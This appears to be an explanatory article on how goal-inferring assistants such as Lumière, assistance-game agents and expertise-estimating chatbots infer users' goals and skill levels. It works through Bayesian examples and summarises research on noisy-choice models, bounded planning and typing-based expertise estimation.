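# Serving users of very different skill with a single goal-inferring assistant

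## One assistant for people of different skill

A goal-inferring assistant is a program or robot that helps a person without being given their goal. It estimates the goal from what the person does or writes, and revises the estimate as they continue. Software help systems, shared-control robot arms, tutoring programs and chatbots all do this to some degree. Developers usually build one assistant for everybody, although users differ widely in skill. Skill here means how reliably a user's actions serve their own goals in a given task. An assistant that interprets all users the same way can help some much better than others.

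Suppose a spreadsheet program offers help when it estimates that a user needs it. A beginner and an accountant each open a menu, do nothing for twenty seconds, and then press undo. The beginner is probably lost and undoing a command that did something unexpected. The accountant may have paused to check a figure in her head, then undone a layout she tried and disliked. The program has recorded the same events from both, but an offer of help would suit the beginner and interrupt the accountant.

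### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft Research worked on almost exactly this case in its Lumière project, which began in 1993. *The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for the Excel spreadsheet that the group first showed to Microsoft's Office division in January 1994. The group had begun by testing whether people could infer users' goals. Subjects with different levels of competence worked through spreadsheet tasks while an Excel expert in another room, who did not know the tasks, watched a copy of the screen and typed advice. The experts could work out what subjects wanted, though often only after a period of confusion. When the experts guessed wrong, subjects took the bad advice seriously and began trying the features it mentioned, which the experts then took as a sign that they had guessed right.

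The prototype used a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. A sudden pause raised the probability that the user would welcome help, although something unrelated could have distracted the user, and the network included that possibility too. Undoing an action, or closing a dialog box as soon as it opened, also counted as evidence about the user's needs. In the network, the need for help depended on the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task. Because people work at different speeds, the software could adjust its time limits to match each user's average rate of commands.

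Lumière modelled a user's needs as depending on both their goals and their competence. Users could state their skill level on a menu. The program also recorded which help topics they had dwelt on and whether they had successfully completed indicator tasks, which suggested competence. It kept the results in a competency profile that persisted between sessions and shifted the estimated probabilities of the user's needs. Unrequested help appeared only when the probability that the user wanted it passed a threshold, which the user could adjust with a slider. The 1998 paper gives no figures on how much the profile improved the help.

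In January 1997 Microsoft shipped a derivative of this work as the Office Assistant, the animated character in Office 97 that many people remember as a paper clip. It covered up to thousands of possible goals in each application, compared with roughly 40 problems in the Excel prototype, but modelled them in less detail. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the Assistant kept no persistent profile and did not reason about competence. It considered only a few recent actions, and users saw its inferences only when they asked for help. Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project* that the unrequested tips came from a fairly simple rule-based system the Office team added on top, which the researchers feared would distract people.

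Many users disliked the result. Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997) collected complaints such as "pesky" and "obnoxious", though the head of the Office 97 design team replied that most feedback had been very positive. Microsoft (2001) announced that it had turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP. There is little evidence that the missing competence model explains the Assistant's unpopularity. Much of the criticism in Salon concerned the character's manner. Salon also described the periodic tips as essentially random, which would irritate beginners and experts alike.

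### The assistance game

Lumière's designers built their models by hand, one application at a time. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) later provided a general theory of the problem. Researchers now call the common framework the assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which describes an assistant trained to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, gives a compact definition.

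A human and an assistant act in the same environment. At each step the environment is in some state *s*, the human takes an action *a*, the assistant takes an action *b*, and both receive the same reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *b*; *g*). The letter *g* stands for the goal, which only the human knows. The assistant sees the history, that is, the states so far and the actions of both players. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a pair of policies is as good as the total reward it can expect:

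*J* = E[*R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …]

Here *R*₁ is the reward at the first step, *R*₂ is the reward at the second, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the reward depends on the true goal, the assistant gains nothing by appearing helpful without being helpful.

A designer can turn this two-player game into a single-agent problem by fixing a human model, an assumption about how a person with a given goal will act. The human then becomes part of the assistant's environment, and their actions have known probabilities under each goal. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that acts step by step while part of the state stays hidden. Here the hidden part is the goal, and the human's actions are evidence about it. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this reduction to Rohin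 Shah and colleagues in 2020. Fern and colleagues had built their framework this way from the start, with a human policy that "need not be optimal in any sense". An assistant policy that achieves the highest *J* with one fixed human policy is called a best response to that policy.

The assistant updates its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule each time the human acts:

new P(*g*) ∝ old P(*g*) × P(*a* | *s*, *g*)

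The assistant gives more weight to goals that make the observed action likely, and less to the others. How likely an action is under each goal depends on the assistant's human model, so two assistants can see the same click and reach different conclusions if one expects careful experts and the other expects people who often make mistakes.

Choosing the best help is hard even with the right beliefs. Fern and colleagues proved that exact planning is PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays practical as problems grow. Their own assistant used a shortcut that scores each possible act of help under every goal, weights the scores by the current probabilities of the goals, and picks the highest. The shortcut assumes that all doubt about the goal will disappear after one step, so it gives no value to an action that only gathers information, such as a question to the user. *Corrigible Assistance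 in One Round* (2026) extends the idea to two players and finds it exact in some settings, roughly those in which human and assistant can each work out the same unambiguous match between goals and actions. Frequent mistakes break that match because a single action then no longer identifies the goal.

The one-agent version also doesn't model how real users learn to work with an assistant. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied repeated play in which both sides learn. Their algorithms guarantee that the pair approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best joint policy. They also proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

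### Noisy choice

Most human models in this field are versions of one formula, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality or noisy choice. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(*a* | *s*, *g*) ∝ exp(β × *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*))

*Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) is the total reward that a person with goal *g* can expect from taking action *a* now and acting well afterwards. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that β = 0 gives completely random choice, and that as β grows without limit the person always picks the best action. For values of β in between, the odds of one action against another are exp(β × the difference in their values), so big mistakes are rarer than small ones.

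This makes β a rough indicator of skill, but designers seldom measure it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb. They argue that it should vary even for one person. Showing a robot a whole movement can be much harder than saying which of two movements is better, so the same user may need a low β for demonstrations and a high β for comparisons.

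For a mixed group of users, the most useful result from Ghosal and colleagues is that assuming too high a β does more harm than assuming one too low. If the assumed β is too high, the assistant treats slips as deliberate choices. After a mistaken action, the likelihood of the true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, and the assistant becomes confident of something false. If the assumed β is too low and the user makes no mistakes, the true goal still fits the user's actions at least as well as any other, and the assistant is only less sure of it than it could be. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when no good estimate is available. This protects beginners but makes experts wait longer for help.

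The formula treats mistakes as random, which is a particular problem for beginners. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that people go wrong in systematic ways, for instance by anchoring on a first number or misjudging small probabilities. A beginner who thinks that deleting a row only hides it will make the same mistake every time, and no value of β describes that habit. Still, Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β to data improved estimates of what people wanted even when their errors were systematic.

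Some of the early evidence for goal-inferring assistants comes from people who suit the noisy-choice formula well. Fern and colleagues gave their assistant a noisy-choice prior that favoured near-optimal users, then tested it with 12 graduate students in computer science. In two simple computer games, the assistant greatly reduced the work the students had to do.

### Skill and legibility

A user's skill depends on the task, so an accountant who is quick in Excel may be a novice in a drawing program. Skill is one part of a user's type, which is everything about the user, apart from the goal, that affects which help is best. Physical ability is another. Someone with a hand tremor may know Excel very well and still click the wrong cell, and larger targets would help them more than a tutorial.

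A user is legible if their actions quickly reveal their goal. The term comes from robotics, where *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two properties of a robot's movement. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

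The same conflict arises for human users, because skilled behaviour can hide a goal. Two tasks in a spreadsheet may begin with the same three commands, so a flawless expert gives no clue about which task it is until the fourth. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If the person were working alone, the best choice would be two paperclips, worth 1.04. But anyone with even a slight preference for paperclips would do the same, so the robot infers a strong preference on average and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot can infer near-indifference and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each lowers the value of the person's own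 items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

People who perform poorly can also reveal a lot to an assistant through their choices. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) considered a person who is still learning which of several options gives the best rewards. Each round, the person suggests an option, and a robot that sees the suggestions but not the rewards decides which option to try. One simple human strategy is to repeat an option that was just rewarded and switch after one that was not. A person using this strategy alone keeps choosing inferior options at a steady rate forever. With the right robot, the pair can match the best possible performance, because each suggestion reveals whether the last option was rewarded.

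### An example with two goals

In a small example, a user has one of two goals, A or B, and the assistant initially assigns them equal probability. At each step the user takes either an action that fits A or one that fits B. An expert picks the action that fits their goal 95% of the time and a novice 65% of the time, independently at each step. If the fitting action is worth one unit more than the other, these rates correspond to a β of about 2.9 for the expert and 0.6 for the novice. The assistant watches until it assigns 90% probability to one goal, then acts on that goal.

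One action from an expert is enough to pass the threshold. An action that fits A is 19 times as likely from an expert who wants A as from one who wants B (0.95 / 0.05), so it raises the probability of A from 50% to 95%. The same action from a novice multiplies the odds by only 1.86 (0.65 / 0.35), which raises the probability to 65%. Actions that fit opposite goals cancel out, so the probability depends on how many more of the novice's actions fit A than B. A lead of two raises it to about 78%, a lead of three to 86.5%, and a lead of four to 92%, which is the first to pass the threshold.

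A novice makes four fitting choices in a row less than a fifth of the time, and building up a lead of four takes about eleven actions on average. The assistant then picks the right goal 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the expert. So the novice waits about eleven times as long as the expert for slightly less reliable help, even though the assistant's model of the novice is exactly right. These figures hold only if the assistant already knows which kind of user it is helping.

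## Telling what a user wants apart from how well they can do it

An assistant seldom knows beforehand whether it is helping an expert or a novice. It has to infer the user's skill from the same actions it uses to infer their goal. When an action is unexpected, the user may want something unusual, or may want something ordinary and have made a mistake.

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied how people guess the word someone is spelling with a tower of lettered blocks. Suppose the player puts an *i* on top of *n* and *k*, and an observer guesses "pink". The player then puts a *t* on top of the *p*. Anyone spelling "pink" would have to take the *t* off again, so the observer drops that guess. In scenarios with such clues, participants guessed considerably more accurately than a program that only completed partial words. But the clue works only if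 the player is competent. A young child who stacks blocks without planning ahead might put the *t* on the *p* and still want "pink".

### Estimating goal and skill together

An assistant can weigh both explanations by treating skill as a second unknown beside the goal. Let *w* stand for the user's skill, and suppose the user has taken actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ in states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. Bayes' rule then gives

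P(*g*, *w* | actions) ∝ P(*g*) × P(*w*) × P(*a*₁ | *s*₁, *g*, *w*) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *s*ₙ, *g*, *w*)

The joint posterior assigns a probability to every combination of goal and skill. Adding up the combinations that share a goal gives the probability of that goal, and adding up those that share a skill level gives the probability of that level. The prior P(*g*) × P(*w*) is right only if experts and novices are equally likely to have each goal. A designer who knows they aren't can instead set a separate prior probability for each combination.

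In the earlier example with goals A and B, an expert's actions fit their goal 95% of the time and a novice's 65%. Suppose that 90% of users are experts, and that a user takes two actions that fit A and then one that fits B (*a*, *a*, *b*).

| Goal and skill | Probability beforehand | Chance of *a*, *a*, *b* | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, expert | 0.45 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 62% |
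| A, novice | 0.05 | 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.148 | 23% |
| B, expert | 0.45 | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 | 3% |
| B, novice | 0.05 | 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.080 | 12% |

The assistant now assigns a probability of about 85% to goal A and 35% to the user being a novice. After the first two actions, these probabilities were 98% and 6%, so the final *b* made the assistant less sure of the goal and much less sure of the user's skill. An assistant that assumed every user was an expert would put A at 95%, and one that assumed every user was a novice would put it at 65%. The joint estimate is the average of these two figures, weighted by the current probability of each skill level.

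A fourth action can settle one question without settling the other. Another *a* would raise the probability of goal A to 94% and lower the probability that the user is a novice to 24%. Another *b* would put A at 50%, leaving the assistant unable to tell the goal but 72% sure that it was helping a novice.

The assistant can infer a user's skill only from how consistent their actions are with each other. When both goals are equally likely, it learns nothing about skill from a single action, because experts and novices are equally likely to start with *a*. But that first *a* already raises the probability of goal A to 92%, so an assistant that acts once a goal reaches 90% would act before learning anything about the user's skill.

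*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) allows for variety among people in a simpler way. Its robot has several policies for each goal and judges how well an action fits a goal by averaging over them. Every policy gets the same weight at every step, however well it has fitted this person so far. In the two-goal example, fixed weights of 90% and 10% would leave the probability of goal A at 92% after *a*, *a*, *b*, because the assistant would never learn that this user is more likely than most to be a novice.

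### What behaviour alone cannot settle

The calculation works only because it assumes that experts and novices both pick a fitting action more often than not. Suppose some users were contrarians, who pick the action that fits the other goal 95% of the time. A contrarian who wants B would produce *a*, *a*, *b* as often as an expert who wants A. If half the users were experts and half were contrarians, no sequence of actions could move the probability of A from 50%.

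Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's competence, biases and mistakes. An observer can learn only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π is consistent with every *R*.

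Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring simple explanations, the usual scientific response to such ambiguity, does not help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. In another, the person wants exactly what they do at each moment and always succeeds. In a third, the person wants the opposite of what they do and always fails. Reversing both the wants and the planner in any sensible explanation also gives another that is about equally simple. Watching the person in more environments does not necessarily remove the ambiguity either.

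Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjectured that the sensible explanation is more complex. Their reason is that a true account of human bias would need a lot of detail. For example, it would have to explain why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

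The theorem limits what an assistant can infer without assumptions. People routinely infer each other's aims and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable want or a reasonable mistake. The noisy-choice formula contains one when β is positive, because it then makes better actions more likely than worse ones, which rules out contrarians.

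Knowing how a person reached a decision can also help reveal what they want. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice calls a bet from Bob. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that his cards are better. These opposite goals lead to the same call. An observer who could follow her reasoning would see whether she was working out odds or studying Bob, but would still have to know what each step meant.

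The most practical remedy is calibration, in which the user does some tasks whose goals the assistant already knows. The assistant can then recognize mistakes and has only the user's skill left to estimate. Calibration still assumes that skill carries over from the practice tasks to the real ones. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a planner's behavior under some reward functions does not determine its behavior under another. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) addresses the related problem of estimating which actions an agent can carry out from how it coordinates with a partner.

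*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a goal-inference model for shared control, calibrated on 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. On 194 further movements, the model picked the right target 74.6% of the time when the cursor was a quarter of the way there, 91.2% at halfway and 98.7% at three quarters. The model uses a single β, so it interprets a swerve the same way whether the user's hand is steady or unsteady.

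### Misjudging β

Ghosal and colleagues advise setting β too low rather than too high, based on simulations in which artificial people moved around small grids of coloured cells. The reward depended on the colours, and a robot had to infer it from one of three kinds of feedback: paths the person demonstrated, choices the person made between two paths, or the moment when the person stopped the robot.

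The researchers varied the person's true β and compared three robots. One always used a β of 1, another was given the true value, and the third estimated it from 20 pieces of feedback on four known rewards. They scored each robot by how much true reward it would lose by pursuing the reward it inferred. When people made so many mistakes that 1 was much too high, the robot with the default value did significantly worse than the robot that estimated β. The robot that estimated β did about as well as the one given the true value. The default did less harm when 1 was too low.

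The two-goal example shows how large the difference can be. One way to score an assistant's belief is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true goal. Lower is better, and an assistant that has learned nothing scores 0.69. These are the average scores after one action:

| | Assistant assumes an expert | Assistant assumes a novice |
|---|---|---|
| User is an expert | 0.20 | 0.46 |
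| User is a novice | 1.08 | 0.65 |

Mistaking an expert for a novice adds 0.26 to the loss, but the assistant's estimate of the goal is still better than it was at the start. Mistaking a novice for an expert adds 0.43 and makes that estimate worse than if the assistant had ignored the user. In 35% of cases the novice's first action is a mistake, and the assistant then gives the true goal a probability of only 5%.

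Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and answered easier questions about which of two paths was better. For each of five goals, the researchers estimated β from the person's feedback on the other four. This improved what the robot inferred from demonstrations and did not worsen what it inferred from comparisons, where people made few mistakes. The sample was small, and the method assumes that people will adopt a goal when a researcher asks them to, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to arrange outside an experiment.

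In their simulations, β also affected which feedback was worth requesting. Demonstrations were most informative when people were highly reliable, and comparisons were more informative when people were less reliable, even with the same β for both kinds of feedback. A person giving a demonstration can choose from many actions, most of which reveal little about the goal, and an unreliable person often chooses one of those. A well-chosen comparison leaves out the uninformative options. An assistant might therefore learn more from a beginner by asking them to choose between two options than by watching them act.

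### Assuming the wrong kind of mistake

Even a well-estimated β does not capture what kind of mistakes a person makes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who were short-sighted, expected good luck, overestimated their control over events, or gave losses and gains the wrong weight. They modelled each bias by changing one part of the equation that a perfect planner would use to value its options. They then measured how well a robot could infer the person's reward function when it knew the bias, and when it assumed the person's choices were noisy.

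A robot that assumed noisy choice often did worse than one that kept its initial beliefs and ignored the person's behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies too far ahead for them to consider. A robot that assumes noisy choice concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more. In many cases, a robot that knew the kind of bias did better than one that assumed noisy choice, even without knowing the bias's strength.

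This seems to conflict with the finding by Ghosal and colleagues that noisy choice is useful even for biased people. One likely reason is that Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, while Ghosal and colleagues estimated it from each simulated person's behaviour. A low estimate limits the damage because the robot draws weaker conclusions from everything the person does. But for simulated people who were too optimistic or too pessimistic about outcomes, an estimated β did no better than the default of 1.

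Chan and colleagues also found that a robot can learn more from a biased person than from a perfect planner, provided it knows the bias. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever speed they preferred, so a robot watching them learned almost nothing about which of four reward functions they had. Its log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for a pure guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which lowered the robot's log loss to 0.690. All these results come from simulations and depend on the robot having an accurate model of the bias, which designers rarely have for real people.

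In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave each judgement its own β instead of modelling each bias. They worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare pairs of chatbot answers and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. A second language model estimated how likely each preference was to reflect a cognitive bias. The higher the estimate, the lower the β and the less the preference counted.

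The researchers simulated people who preferred a biased answer to the correct one three times out of four. A chatbot that learned from these preferences with a fixed β gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time at each of the four values tested. With a separate β for each preference, it was correct 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. Lowering β for everyone fails because it weakens the correct judgements as much as the biased ones. The improvement depended on how well the judging model could detect each bias. On the four biases it could barely detect, the chatbot improved by at most one percentage point. Using the judging model also introduces a normative assumption about which stated preferences to discount. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this risks paternalism.

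### Limited planning

Noisy-choice models describe someone who knows how good each action is but sometimes picks a worse one by mistake. Beginners often don't know which action is good, because they cannot look far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their simulated person searches through possible future states but stops after a limited number, chosen at random. The person then follows the partial plan that looked most promising, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

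To infer a goal, the method runs many copies of this planner, each with its own guess at the goal and the plan, and gives more weight to the copies that predict the observed actions. It can infer the goal even from a failed attempt. In one maze, a player wants a blue gem and must collect two more keys to reach it, but spends their only key on the first door in the way and gets stuck. Some earlier methods would then rule out the blue gem because they assume that people pursue only goals they can still reach. If the player is instead modeled as planning with limited foresight, opening that door is good evidence that they want the blue gem.

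Eight people watched ten such sequences and estimated the goal. The bounded planner's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a noisy-choice method. The researchers also tested the planner on sequences that five people produced. By three quarters of the way through, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a block-stacking task. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the planner's typical search limit in advance, so the method allowed for limited foresight without estimating how much each person had.

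*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) presents a method for inferring a person's goal together with their inference budget, the amount of planning they do. Suppose someone chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find, but settles for the blue one when the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to work out. Noisy choice cannot explain the difference, because it depends only on what each option is worth. A small inference budget can explain it, and suggests that a hint at the start of the route would be enough help.

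The method is computationally practical because many planning procedures improve their answer step by step. One long run produces the answers that every shorter run would have given, so the assistant can compare all of them with little more computation than the longest run needs.

In a test with five artificial maze-walkers, the method recovered their different budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their next moves. A noisy-choice model predicted 20%, and its β did not distinguish the walkers. The test favoured the method because the walkers planned exactly as it assumed.

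The evidence from real people is more mixed. Jacob and colleagues studied a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. The weakest pairs seemed to describe colours literally, while stronger pairs sometimes allowed for how the listener would interpret the words. In chess, the estimated budget rose with the player's rating, but also with the opponent's rating and the time available, so the same person can have a larger budget in a slow game against a strong opponent.

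However, knowing the budget barely improved predictions. In chess, with players grouped by rating, the method predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for a rival method that adjusted a different setting of the same search. In the colour game, it identified the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for noisy choice. Because chess players all want to win, the chess results show that budgets reflect skill, but not that the method can separate skill from unknown goals.

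### Habits and false beliefs

Some mistakes recur because the person has a habit. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes, of which route B is the shortest. The person takes route A four days in a row. A noisy-choice model that is given the destination still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each choice of route A as an independent mistake.

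When the goal is unknown, treating a user's choices as independent can make an assistant far too confident in the wrong goal. Suppose a novice who wants A has the wrong habit at one menu and picks *b* there four times. An assistant that knows the user is a novice, but treats the four choices as independent, gives goal B a probability of 92%. If it assumed instead that people repeat their choices in the same situation, the last three choices would add no evidence, and B would stay at 65%, its probability after the first choice.

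Laidlaw and Dragan capture such consistency by applying noisy choice to whole policies instead of single actions:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × *J*(π))

Here *J*(π) is the total reward that a person following policy π can expect. The model assumes that good policies are more likely than bad ones and that each person sticks to one policy, so every action is evidence about what they will do later. The researchers tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together. It predicted their actions far better than a model of ordinary noisy choice, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. It adapted to each player within a single game of under three minutes. The tests used a known goal, and the model assumes that people are fairly close to optimal, which may not hold for complete beginners.

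Other repeated mistakes come from false beliefs about how something works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assumed that a user acts sensibly given what they believe the controls do. Their method first watches the user perform tasks with known goals and finds the beliefs that best explain the user's actions. When the user later gives a command, the assistant works out what the user expected to happen and takes the action that produces it. For example, if a beginner thinks that deleting a row only hides it, a spreadsheet assistant using this method would hide the row when the beginner tries to delete it.

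Reddy and colleagues tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft between two flags. The beliefs the method recovered explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and the researchers could use them to assist the players.

The method also faces the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. If the assistant sees only one task, it can explain any action by supposing that the user believed it led straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks, or limited how far the user's beliefs could depart from reality. They found that learning the beliefs without known goals was possible in principle but usually too difficult in practice. Their method also assumes that the user's beliefs stay fixed. They consider this reasonable for people who have practised with a system and still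 find it awkward, but a beginner's beliefs may change within minutes.

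## Estimating skill from behaviour and writing

The examples so far assumed that an assistant knows how often experts and novices choose each action. A real program can observe only signals such as pauses, mistakes and choice of words. Lumière used several of these signals along with its indicator tasks. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews later systems that also used such signals. AthosMail, a speech-based email program, adapted to how often users fell silent, interrupted it or asked for help. A help-desk system used the complexity of users' goals and the time they took to reach them. A bus information line estimated callers' skill from the sound of their speech.

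### Signals and their other causes

All of these signals often have causes other than lack of skill, and some of those causes, such as a disability or the user's first language, persist.

| Signal | Usual interpretation | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow work | The task is unfamiliar | Motor impairment, a screen reader, fatigue, a new device |
| Long pauses | The user is lost | Checking a figure, an interruption, reading in a second language |
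| Errors | The user misunderstands the task | Tremor, dyslexia, a small touchscreen |
| Undo | A command went wrong | Trying out alternatives, a slip of the hand |
| Requests for help | The user lacks knowledge | A careful expert checking a detail, a new version of the software |
| Jargon | The user knows the field | Words copied from an assignment or error message |
| Vague or simple phrasing | The user knows little about the topic | A second language, dictation software, an expert in a hurry |
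| Uneven keystrokes | The user is unsure of the words | Motor impairment, fatigue, an unfamiliar keyboard |

Suppose novices pause for a long time before 80% of their commands and experts before 20%. An assistant that starts out undecided will put the probability that the user is a novice at 80% after one long pause and, if it treats pauses as independent, at 98% after three in a row. But an expert who uses a screen reader, software that reads the display aloud, may also pause before 80% of commands to listen. The assistant soon becomes almost certain that this user is a novice, though the pauses are no evidence of it. It treats each pause as independent evidence when they all have the same cause, as with a repeated habit.

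It helps to some extent to compare users with their own usual behaviour, as Lumière did when it adjusted its time limits to each user's rate of commands. A stiff keyboard slows down every word, whereas an unfamiliar subject should mainly slow down the technical ones. But someone writing in a second language may also hesitate most over technical words, even if they know the subject well.

### Borrowed jargon and a timed exam

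Li and colleagues, working on an assistant that answers questions about a commercial customer-data platform, first compared 781 queries from intermediate users with 417 from experts. The experts wrote longer sentences, averaging 11.0 words against 9.7, and used almost twice as many terms from the platform's official dictionary. But they averaged only 0.19 such terms per query, so at least four in five expert queries contained none. A language model rated the queries from 0 (novice) to 2 (expert), and the averages were 0.53 for experts and 0.43 for intermediates. Differences this small make any one query weak evidence of its writer's skill.

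The pattern reversed when people used the assistant during an exam. Novices' queries were almost twice as long as experts' and contained more jargon (an average of 1.97 dictionary terms, against 1.22). The language model also rated the novices higher (0.67, against 0.44). Many novices had repeated the wording of the exam questions, although the researchers had asked them not to. An assistant that estimated skill from these queries could have mistaken novices for experts and given them short, technical answers.

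The assistant in the exam did not have this problem because it took each participant's skill from their job role. Experts in the platform had told the researchers how much a typical person in each role knows about each part of it. For every query, the assistant identified the relevant part of the platform and looked up the user's level for that part. It gave novices plain, step-by-step explanations and experts brief answers with more jargon.

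Li and colleagues recruited 16 people but excluded three experts who never consulted the assistant. The remaining five novices, four intermediates and four experts each answered two sets of eight certification questions, with ten minutes per set. They used the adapted assistant for one set and an ordinary version for the other. On questions where participants consulted the assistant, they averaged 62.0% with the adapted version and 58.1% with the ordinary one. Novices scored higher with the adapted version (56.0% against 49.2%), as did experts (74.2% against 68.3%), but intermediates scored lower (51.3% against 56.3%). These differences could easily be due to chance because the groups were so small that one more correct answer from one novice would raise the novices' average by at least 2.5 points.

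Participants found the adapted assistant slightly more helpful and felt less rushed, but they reported more mental effort and frustration and found its answers harder to understand. Li and colleagues suspect that the answers for novices were too long, and arrived too slowly, for a timed exam. When four of the novices later compared answers without a time limit, they preferred the adapted ones about four times out of five.

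### ExPerT

Typing can reveal whether a user is comfortable with the technical words they use. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) combined how users typed with what they wrote to estimate their expertise on each question they asked a chatbot. Forty students of chemistry, computer science and business spent 25 minutes researching a topic in each of the three fields. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the students had to type every word. The students asked 1,270 questions in total and, before each one, rated their expertise on it from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert).

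These ratings varied between fields and between topics within a field, and some students changed their ratings as they learned more or encountered something unexpected. The ratings were also somewhat related to actual knowledge. On a nine-question quiz, students who called themselves novices in a field averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, while those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged above 7.

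For each word, ExPerT measures how long the user holds down each key and four kinds of interval between one key and the next. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of each measurement, then adds the typing speed and the number of backspaces, which makes twelve numbers per word. It also records deleted false starts and cursor movements. ExPerT gives all this to a language model as text, together with the question. The model also receives ten other questions from the same user, with the user's typing data and self-ratings.

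The researchers instructed the model to start from the user's level in those ten examples and normally move at most one level up or down. Asking for a definition usually lowers the estimate, and asking how to apply a concept can raise it. Keystrokes count only on technical terms, where hesitation and corrections can lower the estimate but smooth typing alone cannot raise it. In one case, a self-rated expert asked the chatbot for everything it knew about two methods of scheduling computer processes. From the text alone, the model classified the request as a novice's because it was so broad. Given the typing data as well, the model noted that the user had typed the technical terms without hesitation, as in an earlier expert question, and correctly chose "expert".

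| Method | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.600 |
| Strongest earlier method | 1.162 |
| Typing only | 0.790 |
| Text only | 0.488 |
| ExPerT (text and typing) | 0.398 |

The drop in average error from 1.162 with the strongest earlier method to 0.398 with keystrokes overstates what typing adds. Students rated themselves novices on 651 of the 1,270 questions, so a program that always answered "novice" would have an average error of 0.95 and beat the earlier method. That method also used an older, smaller language model. The text-only version is a fairer comparison because it had the same model as the keystroke version and the user's own rated examples. Adding keystrokes reduced the text-only version's error by about 18%.

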